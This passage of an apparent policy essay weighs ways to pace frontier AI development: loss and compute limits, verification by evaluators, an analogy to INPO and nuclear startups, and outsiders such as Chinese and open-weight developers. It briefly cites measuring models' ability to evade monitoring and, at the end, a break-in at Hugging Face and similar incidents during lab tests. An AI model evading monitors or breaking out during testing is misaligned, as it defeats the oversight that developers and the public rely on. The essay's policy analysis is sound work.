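Pachocki suggested basing the common limits partly on pretraining loss. Developers first train a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published its figures for 13 models in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that these fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Because pretraining loss registers such a change, it could be useful for pacing AI development.

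Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three problems with using it as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A company can also shift the figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. And a cap on loss might push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

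oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four of OpenAI's older models, with their scores on an index of overall ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in ability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Each company also measures loss on its own computer code. Outsiders can therefore compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves, so the same limit could not be used for both.

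Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would be harder to cheat, but companies would have more to argue about when the measures conflicted. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

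#### Compute for research

Another approach is to limit the total computing power a company spends on making AI more capable, including what it spends on experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this would work better than one might expect. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45.

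Suppose that AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive. The company progresses four times as fast if its computing power also quadruples, but only about 2.1 times as fast if a rule holds its computing power constant, because researchers then have more ideas than they can test. The exponents in the equation behind these figures are uncertain, but Tadepalli says his conclusion does not depend on that equation. His conclusion also does not contradict Kaplan, who calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The final training of one model is only part of what a company spends.

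Somebody would still have to decide which work counts toward a company's limit. A company near its limit could describe a training run as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases toward the limit, since counting harmless work does less damage than missing work that speeds up AI. They would exempt only narrow kinds of safety and product work, and are willing to drop those exemptions if they cause too many disputes. Dropping them would make the rule easier to enforce, but companies would have to count genuine safety research against their limits.

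Inspectors would need to see figures that companies guard closely. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed publishing measures of how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. It also let METR study how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

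That motive is reasonable, and even good for pacing. But a competitor asked to slow down will want proof that Anthropic has slowed down too, and the proof may contain the methods Anthropic needs to hide. An independent evaluator could see the evidence and tell the others only whether each company had kept to its limit. The companies would then have to trust the evaluator, as utilities trust INPO's grades.

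### INPO and the reactor startups

An industry body's rules do not bind companies outside it, even if every member obeys them. Every American nuclear utility had belonged to INPO for decades, but in 2026 INPO faced this problem on a large scale for the first time. Dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, wanted to build new kinds of reactor. Nine of them were taking part in a federal pilot programme that aimed to have reactors running by 4 July. Camacho found that only one of the nine, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April.

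An adviser to the startup Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had decided how to oversee very small commercial reactors. He also thought adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors raised questions. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that newcomers question anything that does not directly help them make money, and have not yet seen the gains in reliability that established utilities get from INPO. Some developers also worry about disclosing their designs, and INPO has been drawing up confidentiality agreements so that it can at least talk to them.

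The figure of one in nine makes INPO's position look worse than it is. Its supplier programme had 11 companies, it had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more, and it was in early talks with another five. Oklo, also in the pilot, hoped to join as early as 2026. Three others said they might take part in INPO's programmes, and four did not say. Joining the supplier programme is also a smaller commitment than accepting inspections, as utilities do, and many of these companies were years away from generating electricity.

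INPO can wait to bring startups under its standards, because a startup that wants to run a commercial reactor will need a licence and insurance, and insurers take those standards into account. Until then, INPO's members are exposed to accidents at companies they cannot inspect. An accident at a startup's first reactor would damage the reputation of utilities that have run theirs safely for forty years, while the startup would have much less to lose.

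### Who would be outside an AI agreement

New AI developers have some of the same reasons to stay out. They have methods to protect, and they may suspect that the largest companies wrote the rules to suit large companies, as Cohere's chief executive did when he spoke of a cartel. A slowdown would also hurt new developers most if it kept the current leaders ahead. Altman told the Security Council that common standards should not lock in incumbents.

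Still, not all newcomers oppose restraint. The signatories of Pacing the Frontier include the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. But an AI startup does not need a licence, and no insurer expects it to join an industry body, so such a body could not rely on newcomers needing to join.

Open-weight models pose a different problem because developers cannot take back published weights, and no industry body can supervise everyone who runs a copy. Such a body could still ask developers not to train more capable models. It would have to persuade far fewer organizations than there are users, because training a leading model still takes far more computing power than running it.

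The companies disagree on what to do about open-weights models. Anthropic did not sign the July letter defending them. Three days after the letter, it published its own position, saying that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, according to Willison (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

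Chinese companies are the hardest to bind, because an American body could not expel them from anything they need and American courts have little power over them. They also produce many of the open-weight models that American companies fear losing customers to. Any limit on them would have to come from the Chinese government or an agreement between governments. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline does not limit what either country may build. Trump also rejected a global approach in September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

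### Do outsiders make restraint futile?

Many people at the AI companies and in Washington think that a slowdown by American developers would give the lead to China or to whoever was least careful. Anthropic and OpenAI made a version of this argument in their cryptography statement, noting that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

Suppose the members of an agreement are eight months ahead of the best outsider, and a model they would normally build in a year is dangerous. If they slow to half speed, they will need two years to build it, but the outsider, still working at full speed, will build it in 20 months. The agreement will have delayed the first dangerous model by eight months, the length of the members' lead. Slowing down further would not delay it any more and would only leave the members further behind.

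So if outsiders ignore an agreement, it can gain only as much time as its members are ahead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. In this example, the members could get only eight months by themselves. That is more than the biologists took in 1974, but using all of it would mean giving up their lead.

The example assumes that the outsider's speed doesn't depend on what the members do. In practice, an outsider that trains on the outputs of leading models will probably slow down when those models stop improving. It also needs advanced chips, and Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to them. If China's developers rely heavily on American models and chips, a slowdown by the leaders would gain more time than their lead alone suggests, but it would gain little extra if those developers can manage without them.

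Some experts told Fortune that the answer is an agreement like those on nuclear arms, in which each side accepts limits and can verify that the other complies. This would meet the objection because the agreement would bind China too. Governments would then make the decision instead of an industry body. The body could still help by working out what to measure and testing the methods on its own members, which would give governments something to negotiate about.

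The futility argument is also weaker against safety rules than against a slowdown. The break-in at Hugging Face and the similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta happened during leading American companies' own tests. An agreement to monitor every test would have reduced the danger of such incidents regardless of what anyone did in China, and a company gives up very little of its lead by keeping its monitors on.
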